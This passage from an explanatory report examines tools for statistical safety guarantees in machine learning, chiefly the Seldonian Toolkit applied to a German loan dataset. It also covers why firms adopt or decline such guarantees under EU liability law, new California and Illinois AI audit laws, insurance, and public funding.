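For a constraint with several parts, such as a gap in approval rates, the Engine bounds each rate separately and then combines the bounds. To bound a difference, UMass' *Advanced Topics* subtracts the lowest plausible value of one rate from the highest plausible value of the other. Suppose a model approves 60% of 1,000 men and 50% of 1,000 women in the safety data. If the Engine splits δ = 0.05 equally among four *t* bounds, the men's rate is between 56.5% and 63.5% and the women's between 46.5% and 53.5%. The gap could then be as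 large as 17 points, so the model fails a 15-point limit. It would pass with a *t* bound computed directly on the difference, which would be 14.3 points. The Engine's method works for a wide range of formulas, but it can need more data than a test designed for one of them.

The Experiments library repeats the whole procedure with increasing amounts of data. It plots how often the algorithm returns a model, how well the returned models perform, and how often they break the constraint. For the German borrowers, Seldonian ML ran 50 trials at each of 15 amounts of data. The Engine's models never broke the constraint, while those from ordinary logistic regression and from Fairlearn often did. But even with all 1,000 records, the Engine sometimes returned no model.

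These plots are more useful for planning than for checking δ. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* of the Experiments library explains that a user with one real data set can only approximate the truth by resampling it. The loan example draws each trial's data from the original 1,000 records and evaluates the model on those same records, so the evaluation partly reuses the training data. Also, 50 trials without a violation at one data size only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5.8%, which isn't quite enough to confirm a δ of 5%.

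### Bounds, bugs and releases

Hoag and colleagues describe the Seldonian Toolkit as "provably guaranteeing" the user's requirements, but its *Tutorial E* says the toolkit supports only quasi-Seldonian algorithms. The usual safety test uses the *t* bound. The toolkit's *Coming soon* page put Hoeffding's inequality at the top of the plans for spring 2023, but the *Changelog* doesn't list it among the features added since.

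Adding a stricter bound needs no new theory. The Engine's tuning utilities already include a function for the exact binomial bound, under the name Clopper–Pearson. Using it in the safety test for harms that either happen or don't, such as missed tumours, looks like a modest programming job.

The changelog also lists a bug, since fixed, in which the Engine sometimes used the wrong number of records to calculate a confidence interval. Counting 1,000 records for a group with only 100, for example, would shrink the margin to about a third of its correct size. A proof about the algorithm can't reveal this kind of coding mistake. A lender that had approved models with the faulty version would need to recalculate the bounds for those models.

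The Engine works with models from scikit-learn, PyTorch and TensorFlow, and its developers later added decision trees and random forests. The piwheels package listing *seldonian-experiments* dates version 0.2.5 of the Experiments library to 14 January 2024. Another listing, *Core library for Seldonian algorithms*, shows version 0.8.11 of the Engine in the same month. Both versions are pre-releases under the developers' numbering scheme. The listings were current only to January 2024, so there may be later releases.

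### Tools for the other methods

Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, is a constrained-optimisation library. One of its methods retrains an ordinary classifier many times with different weights on the records, until the gap between groups in the training data is small enough. It doesn't then run a safety test on fresh data. Hoag and colleagues cite two literature reviews that found no fairness methods with high-confidence guarantees other than Seldonian algorithms.

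Fairlearn's constraints can also differ from the toolkit's. Seldonian ML explains that Fairlearn compares each group with the overall average, while the toolkit compares the groups with each other. Suppose a model labels 10% of men and 12% of women as high risk, and there are equal numbers of each, so the average is 11%. The ratio of the men's rate to the women's is 0.83, which is below a minimum of 0.9. But the same model passes Fairlearn's version, because the ratio of the men's rate to the average is 0.91 and the ratio of the average to the women's rate is 0.92. When Seldonian ML changed the toolkit's constraint to match Fairlearn's, Fairlearn's models still often violated it.

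Researchers from Microsoft and the accounting firm EY applied Fairlearn to loan decisions in *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit* (Dudík, Chen and colleagues, 2020). Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions* recreates the analysis with a partly artificial data set because the original loan data aren't public. The original study shows that a large firm tried the library on a real lending problem, but not that a lender put the resulting model into service.

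SSBC is a conformal prediction library designed for small calibration sets. Its guarantee is meant to hold, with a stated confidence, for the calibration set a clinic actually has, rather than on average over possible sets. For 95% confidence, the clinic with 99 scans and a 90% target would have to use the 95th smallest score as its threshold instead of the 90th, so it would send more cases to a radiologist.

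The table adds two tools covered earlier, the verifier α,β-CROWN and Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which test a chatbot's answers against a written policy while it runs:

| Tool | Inputs | Guarantee | Supported models | Maintenance | Industrial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldonian Toolkit | Data, constraints and δ | Constraint holds with confidence of about 1 − δ | scikit-learn, PyTorch and TensorFlow models | Pre-release; versions listed to January 2024 | None named; tried by student groups |
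| Fairlearn | Data, groups and a fairness limit | Limit roughly met on training data | Ordinary classifiers and regression models | Open source; 0.12 or later | Microsoft and EY trial on loan data, 2020 |
| SSBC | Calibration data and a target error rate | Coverage with a stated confidence | Classifiers that output probabilities | Public documentation | None named in its documentation |
| α,β-CROWN | Network, input region and property | Proof for every input in the region, assuming exact arithmetic | Neural networks, with limits on size and design | Won the 2026 competition | Aerospace test problems, not a product |
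| Automated Reasoning checks | Written policy and a draft answer | Correct result if the translation into formulas is correct | Chatbots that answer from a written policy | Commercial Amazon service | On general sale since August 2025 |

Each tool covers one step. A lender that wants to release a model still has to build the rest of the process itself.

### Preparing the loan data

To put the German loan model into service, the lender first has to record exactly which data it used. The specification file contains the data set, so keeping the file preserves a copy. But Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Engine documentation* lists no module for tracking versions of the data. If someone corrects 50 records next month, the lender needs another way to tell which version the model passed the safety test on. The file is also in Python's pickle format, which can run hidden code when someone opens it.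 Both are engineering problems, and the lender can address them by storing the data in a plain format with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits a record.

Data preparation also happens outside the Engine. For the German borrowers, Seldonian ML converted 13 categorical features into columns of zeros and ones and rescaled seven numerical features before the Engine split the records. The rescaling subtracted each feature's average and divided by its standard deviation, both calculated from all 1,000 records, including the 600 later used as safety data. This breaks a condition of the proof, which requires the algorithm to choose its candidate without using the safety data. Rescaling this way probably has a tiny effect, but the effect could be large if the lender also used all the records to decide which features predict default.

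The lender also has to prepare new applications the same way as the test data. Suppose loans in the original data average €3,000, with a standard deviation of €2,000. A €5,000 loan becomes (5,000 − 3,000) / 2,000 = 1. If the live system recalculates the average each month and it rises to €4,000, the same loan becomes 0.5, and the model treats it as a smaller loan than it is. The safety test did not cover that version of the system. The lender can avoid both problems by calculating the averages from the candidate data alone, freezing them, and testing the preparation code and the model as one unit.

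The order of the records can also matter, because the sample code in UMass' *Safety Test* puts the first 40% of the file in the candidate data and the rest in the safety data without shuffling. If the lender's file lists repaid loans first, the two sets will contain very different borrowers. UMass says that the 40% is arbitrary and that the best way to choose the split is an open question. A poor split can waste data, but it doesn't invalidate the guarantee if the lender chooses it in advance.

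### Protecting the safety data

The Engine makes it easy to run the safety test repeatedly. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.seldonian_algorithm.SeldonianAlgorithm* reference page, an engineer can give the test a model from any source. The documented settings don't include a count of earlier tests, so an engineer could test twenty models on the same records, each at the full δ. Another command displays the exact upper bounds from the latest test, which would help the engineer tailor the next model to those records.

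The Seldonian Toolkit includes a safer way to tune a model. Its *seldonian.hyperparam_search.HyperparamSearch* page describes a search that draws practice training and safety sets from the candidate data. The search tries different settings on these sets and looks for the ones most likely to pass the safety test, so the real safety data can stay unused until tuning is finished.

A lender could enforce this by keeping the safety data on a server that developers can't read. The server would count the tests, assign each one a share of δ and report only whether the model passed. Statisticians have long known how to divide δ, so building the server is an engineering job. Theorists are still working on more efficient methods. *From Tuning to Guarantees*, a tutorial at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, presents a framework for choosing a model's settings with statistical guarantees.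 Reusing the data is harder if developers can study detailed results.

### Handling No Solution Found

If the model fails the safety test, the Engine returns the text "NSF" instead of a model. The lender's own code has to check for this, keep the old model in service and alert someone.

The training log helps to find the cause by recording whether the Engine found any model that it predicted would pass. If it didn't, the constraint may be too strict, the training settings may be poor, or there may be too little data. If it did and the model still failed, the model probably fitted the candidate data too closely or failed the test by chance. The log uses only candidate data, so reading it doesn't use up any δ. A failed search doesn't prove that no acceptable neural network exists. Proving that is a theoretical problem and may be impractical for large networks.

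It would also help to know what working engineers do when a tool refuses to return a model. Pandey, a student at TU Delft, conducted 29 think-aloud interviews with industry practitioners about Fairlearn and the similar toolkit AI Fairness 360 to find out whether the choice of toolkit affected their practices. But neither toolkit is designed to withhold a model when evidence is weak, so the interviews can't show whether a team with a deadline would accept No Solution Found or keep retrying until something passed. The students who tried the Seldonian Toolkit had no loan business depending on their models, so their experience doesn't answer the question either.

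### Retesting, monitoring and audit

After release, the lender has to retest whenever it changes the model or the data preparation, and recalculate the old bounds when a software update fixes an error in them. The lender could automate the tests, as ordinary software teams do, but repeated tests may need data on new borrowers, which automation can't supply.

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* on facial recognition states that its guarantee holds as long as new data come from the same distribution as the training data. The Engine's documentation lists no module that checks this after deployment. A monthly comparison of incomes, ages and approval rates would be simple to add. Hoag and colleagues also list algorithms for changed populations as possible future extensions, and adding them is mainly engineering too. But these algorithms require the lender to know the change or set limits on it in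 advance. There is still no useful theoretical bound for changes that nobody anticipated, especially when it takes a year to learn who defaulted.

An auditor would also need better records. The Engine saves its training log as another pickle file, while the Experiments library writes rows such as "0.61, 36, 0.67, True, False" (decimals shortened). This row means trial 36 used 61% of the data, scored 0.67 for performance, passed the safety test and didn't break the constraint. A statistician can follow that, but a bank examiner would want a page giving the limit in words, along with the population, the data version, the software version, the upper bound and the person who approved the release. SSBC has a reporting module, and a similar one for the Engine would need no new theory. The page should also give the number of safety tests the lender ran. The software should count these automatically,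 because a developer may not think to report the failures before a pass.

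## Why firms adopt or decline guarantees

Most of the cost of a guarantee comes from data, labour and rejected models, so free software doesn't remove it. A firm will pay only if it expects to recover the money.

Suppose a guarantee costs a firm $2 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm. (The firm and its figures are invented, as are the other sums in this section unless they have a source.) Society gains $3 million. But much of the harm may fall on patients, borrowers or other drivers, who may never be able to recover it from the firm. A firm that bears 20% of the harm would save $1 million, so it declines. A firm that bears 50% would save $2.5 million, so it adopts. The break-even share is 2/5, or 40%. More generally, a firm adopts if:

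share of harm borne × harm prevented + other benefits > cost + other losses

When deciding whether to adopt a guarantee, a firm should count only the harm that ordinary testing would miss. Suppose a guarantee costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of harm. If a $0.5 million test on held-out data would prevent $4 million of that harm, the guarantee prevents only $1 million more and costs $1.5 million more, so even a firm that bore all the harm would stop at ordinary testing. If the test would prevent only $1 million, the guarantee prevents $4 million more for the same extra $1.5 million, and is worth adopting for a firm that bears more than 37.5% of the harm.

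### Buyers who can't tell strong guarantees from weak ones

Two vendors can both advertise a tumour classifier to a clinic as "guaranteed at 95% confidence", even if one tested a single model with an exact bound and the other tested twenty models on the same scans and reported the one that passed.

Vendors may stop offering strong guarantees if buyers can't tell them from weak ones. Suppose a strong guarantee is worth $3 million to buyers and costs $2 million to produce, while a weak one is worth $0.5 million and costs $0.1 million. If buyers think half the guarantees are strong, they will pay up to $1.75 million for one. This doesn't cover the cost of a strong guarantee, so vendors stop offering them, and the price falls to $0.5 million. Vendors can keep offering strong guarantees only if buyers believe that at least 60% of guarantees are strong. The economist George Akerlof described this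 problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. Its application to machine learning guarantees is theoretical, but the conditions for it exist. For example, a buyer has to read the Seldonian Toolkit's tutorials to learn that its "provable" guarantee is approximate.

The usual reply is that an independent auditor can check what the buyer can't. California's AB 1405, which the governor signed in September 2026, creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit must be registered. Auditors must also avoid conflicts of interest and give the client a signed report, and the public can report misconduct.

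Citizen Portal reports that at a hearing on an earlier draft, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compared such audits to audits of financial statements. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that AI auditing has no objective standards yet, so a registry would lead to audits of uneven quality and "breed distrust".

The Chamber has a point, because a registry can identify auditors without showing which audits are good. But a statistical guarantee is easier to audit than a general claim of safety. An auditor can recalculate the bound and check how many tests the vendor ran. It is harder to judge whether the constraint measures the harm that matters to the buyer.

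### When a refused release helps a rival

A safety test sometimes refuses a good model, and a competitor without such a test can release its own in the meantime. Take the firm that bears 50% of the harm and gains $0.5 million from a guarantee. Suppose the test has a 30% chance of refusing its next model, and a refusal would shift $4 million of profit to its only rival. The expected loss is $1.2 million. If the rival is in the same position, the firm's expected gain, in millions of dollars, is:

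| | Rival adopts | Rival declines |
|---|---|---|
| Firm adopts | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Firm declines | +1.2 | 0 |

The firm does better by declining the guarantee, whether or not its rival adopts one. The rival reasons the same way, so both decline and gain nothing, although each would have gained $0.5 million if both had adopted.

One solution is to reduce the chance of refusal. Below 12.5%, each firm would adopt the guarantee regardless of what the other did, although reaching that figure might require more test data. The other solution is a rule requiring both firms to take the test.

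Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of this pressure, although it concerns a pledge and not a mathematical guarantee. Earlier versions of the policy, which sets the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, committed Anthropic to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

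Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that a single company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards by itself, that tests of dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results, and that US politics had turned towards competitiveness.

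The argument about pausing unilaterally matches the table. A company that only wanted to keep selling would make the same argument, so it's impossible to tell from the stated reasons how much weight Anthropic gave to safety and how much to revenue. The ambiguous tests would be a problem even without competitors, because a rule to pause at a threshold is hard to apply if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it.

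In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a rule that would bind every developer. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI auditing, quotes the essay. Amodei wants regulators to treat frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory testing by a qualified third party and the power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would have independent evaluators publish reviews of each developer's risk report. Such a rule would address the competitive problem among the firms it covers, but developers in other countries could still go ahead. The rule relies on expert judgement and doesn't require a mathematical guarantee.

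### Documented risks in court

A developer that proves its classifier misses at most 5% of tumours has also put in writing that it accepted a miss rate of up to 5%. Its lawyers may worry that a judge would view that record unfavourably.

This matters more under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It applies to products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they weren't careless, and they can't exclude this liability by contract. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

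The directive covers injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. A patient whose tumour a classifier missed could therefore have a claim, but a borrower whom a lender's model unfairly refused could not claim under the directive for the refusal itself. The directive raises the share of harm that the classifier's developer bears, but has little effect on the share that the lender bears.

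If the patient presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant test records. The patient could then cite a 2015 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators made by Boston Scientific. According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, the court held that devices from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the individual device was faulty. If competing classifiers miss 2% of tumours, a document that accepts a 5% miss rate could support a similar argument. It is unclear how far courts will extend that reasoning to software.

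However, avoiding the test is a poor defence. A court must presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, for example because of technical complexity. According to DataGuidance, the patient can show this difficulty without explaining the AI system's specific characteristics. The developer can rebut the presumption, but it has little evidence for doing so if it never tested its model.

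The directive also lets a manufacturer escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific knowledge. If the classifier misses 8% of tumours and a standard test on 1,000 cases would have revealed this, the developer can't easily rely on that defence.

Developers still have some incentive to stay ignorant. A court presumes a defect if a developer withholds records it was ordered to disclose, but a developer with no records has nothing to withhold. On balance, documentation probably helps firms whose products compare well with the alternatives and hurts firms whose products compare badly.

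Inside Privacy, a legal blog, expects the directive to lead to more claims. If more claims raised the hypothetical firm's share of the harm from 20% to 45%, the guarantee would save the firm $2.25 million, and the firm would adopt it.

The effect will vary by country at first. Fewer than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three member states that had written the directive into national law, twelve with draft legislation, and five with no known public progress. Finland plans to keep denying manufacturers the defence based on scientific knowledge, and the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier for claimants to trigger the presumptions.

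### Narrow guarantees and broad advertising

Suppose a verifier proves that a classifier's labels for certain test scans stay the same when no pixel changes by more than 1/255, and the vendor then advertises the product as "mathematically proven safe". The proof is correct, but a clinic that believes the advertisement may stop sending doubtful scans to a radiologist, and more patients could be harmed than if there were no proof.

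The simplest remedy is to print the specification next to the claim. The EU directive gives some vendors a reason to do so, because courts must consider how a manufacturer presents its product when they assess whether it is defective. A vendor that advertises general safety may therefore raise the standard its product has to meet. Courts must also consider whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage failed to do so, which could matter to a firm that sells a run-time monitor as protection against crashes.

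Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The Act wouldn't apply to the brochure, because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and only risks of mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage. The clinic would have to rely on ordinary law against misleading advertising.

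### What firms stand to gain

However, a guarantee may let a firm enter a market otherwise closed to it. If the firm that bears 20% of the harm could earn an extra $1.5 million from a regulated market, it would gain $2.5 million in total and adopt the guarantee. New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a think-tank paper, argues that the lack of guarantees keeps machine learning out of safety-critical work and sharply limits its economic effect. This is an opinion about what firms would do, not a measurement, but regulators do demand evidence in such markets. Aircraft makers need certification, and medical device makers with an authorised change control plan can make planned updates without a new application for each one.

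Guarantees could also make procurement cheaper. Suppose 20 hospitals each spend $50,000 checking a classifier before they buy it, and a guarantee they trusted would cut this to $10,000. Together they would save $800,000, though the vendor might capture some of that by raising its price. The saving would be smaller in practice because each hospital would still need a local test, since a guarantee based on one hospital's patients may not hold for another's.

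The most direct benefit of a guarantee is fewer failures, which matters most to a firm that bears the harm itself. The available examples fit this pattern. Google accepted strict limits on a learned system that cooled its own data centres, where it would have paid for any overheating. Several researchers who developed conformal policy control have worked at Prescient Design, part of the drug company Genentech. A drug company that tests infeasible molecules wastes its own money, and Prinster and colleagues report that moderate limits on risk can improve results by avoiding such waste. By contrast, users bore most of the harm in Meta's housing advertising, and the company agreed to numerical targets only after the Justice Department sued.

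These examples are weak evidence because they are few and hand-picked, and none shows a firm relying on a mathematical guarantee in a live system. Amazon's sale of Automated Reasoning checks suggests that a large firm expects customers to pay for formal checks, but it doesn't show how many do or what they save. The public accounts of these systems don't include the firms' own calculations, so the adoption formula is still mostly theoretical.

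### What current rules reward

None of the main new rules in the EU, California and Illinois explicitly gives firms more credit for a mathematical guarantee than for ordinary testing. The rules still affect whether firms adopt guarantees, because they change who pays for harm and what evidence a firm needs.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the language of guarantees. It requires developers of high-risk systems to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance. A safety test with a stated τ and δ would fit this requirement well, but so would an ordinary test with a pass mark. The EU has also delayed these duties. According to a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical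 devices.

The delay to the AI Act's duties lets a firm postpone spending on compliance. Under the liability directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. Claimants can't use a breach of the Act's duties to trigger this presumption until those duties start, although other safety laws still apply.

#### California's SB 813

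SB 813 lets California designate expert auditors as *independent verification organisations*. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so one could propose high-confidence bounds and another conventional tests. Developers do not have to hire any of these organisations, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

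In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early version of the bill offered developers much stronger protection. Courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, unless the plaintiff showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

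Such a presumption could have rewarded the wrong thing. Suppose a firm expects $8 million of harm without a guarantee and $3 million with one, and certification cuts its share of the harm from 50% to 20%. A lax certifier also accepts a $100,000 test that prevents nothing:

| Firm's choice | Share of harm | Cost of test | Firm's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, no certificate | 50% of $8 million | 0 | $4 million |
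| Weak test, certified | 20% of $8 million | $0.1 million | $1.7 million |
| Guarantee, certified | 20% of $3 million | $2 million | $2.6 million |

A legal reward for certification encourages strong guarantees only if certifiers reject weak ones, because otherwise a firm would choose a weak test. A later draft of the bill included an "advanced safety standard" to address this, for systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The final law omits that standard.

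California has set up an auditing system without requiring anyone to use it. MLex (2026) quotes a policy analyst who expects audit requirements to follow and predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

#### Illinois's SB 315

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and its fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days.

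Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. But developers write much of the standard themselves, and according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards.

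A developer could put a statistical guarantee in its framework, and the auditor would then have to check it. But the Act may discourage this, because a promise that "the harmful-answer rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence" can clearly fail an audit, while a promise to "apply appropriate mitigations" rarely will. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). A million dollars is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue, so the reputational damage from a bad report may matter more than the fine.

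| Rule | When it applies | What it requires | How a guarantee could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | December 2027 or August 2028 | Testing against thresholds set in advance | As one way to meet the thresholds |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products first marketed after 8 December 2026 | Compensation for harm from defects | As evidence in court |
| California SB 813 | January 2027, with criteria due by January 2028 | No audit; developers may volunteer | As part of a voluntary audit |
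| California AB 1405 | January 2029 | Registration of anyone who sells or conducts covered audits | Only if the audit includes it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | A published framework and a yearly audit | If the developer puts it in the framework |

### Insurance for AI performance

An insurer could reward guarantees even where the law doesn't. Performance insurance pays out if an AI system performs below an agreed level. Insurers sometimes call this a performance guarantee, but it doesn't prove anything about the system.

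Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has offered cover for losses from underperforming AI tools since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering similar cover in 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Other insurers have moved away from covering AI, and since January 2026 US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. The law firm Reed Smith advises companies to recheck their product liability, cyber and technology cover, including the exclusions, against the new EU directive.

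Insurance can strengthen or weaken the case for a guarantee. If the firm that bears 50% of the harm buys full cover at a flat price, the $2.5 million benefit of the guarantee goes to the insurer, and the firm has no reason to spend $2 million on it. If the insurer instead cuts the premium by $2.5 million for firms with a guarantee, the firm adopts one. To set that discount, the insurer needs to know how much a guarantee reduces expected claims, which it can't work out from δ alone.

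Suppose 100 developers each run a safety test with δ = 0.05, and an insurer will pay $1 million for every returned model that breaks its constraint. On average, the tests will return at most five such models. If nearly all the tests return a model, the expected payout is at most about $50,000 per policy. But if the tests reject 90 models and five of the other ten break their constraints, the payout is $500,000 per policy. The insurer would therefore need the tests' rejection rate as well as the certificates of the models that passed.

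Distribution shift is a bigger problem for insurers, because it can make many systems fail at once. If an insurer covers 100 clinics, each with an independent 5% yearly chance of a $1 million loss, it will pay more than $10 million in only about 1% of years. If all the clinics use the same classifier and a new type of scanner would make it fail at all of them, the insurer could pay nothing in 19 years out of 20 and $100 million in the other. The average is $5 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second. A statistical guarantee doesn't cover that shift, so the insurer would have to monitor the clinics or exclude the risk, which would leave the clinics to bear it.

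### Public funding and ARIA

Governments can also lower the cost of guarantees by funding shared tools, which a single firm has little reason to pay for if its competitors can use them for free. If such tools cut the cost of the hypothetical guarantee from $2 million to $0.8 million, the break-even share of harm would fall from 40% to 16%, and the firm that bears 20% would adopt the guarantee.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds this kind of work through its Safeguarded AI programme, which grew out of proposals for guaranteed safe AI that Dalrymple and colleagues made in 2024. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme has £59 million and now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical cyber systems and *cyber-physical* ones, in which software controls physical equipment. Its open funding call is for cybersecurity.

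Part of the programme is building a common language in which people, and later AI systems, can write a model of the world, a safety specification and a *proof certificate*. The certificate is a proof that a controller meets the specification in the modelled world, and a computer can check it efficiently. Many of the projects are in pure mathematics, such as category theory. Some have closed, while others continue, including an Oxford project on certifying AI agents and a York project on verifying systems that behave randomly.

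Provable safety constraints could help a firm whose learned controller runs a power network or a factory, if the model of the equipment is accurate. They would help a lender or clinic much less, because data is the main cost for those organizations.

The New Lines Institute recommends that the US government spend $1.5 billion over five years on safety-critical *neuro-symbolic* AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. It also recommends a national research institute for one area of application, with $80–100 million over five years. Neither proposal would pay for a firm's test data.
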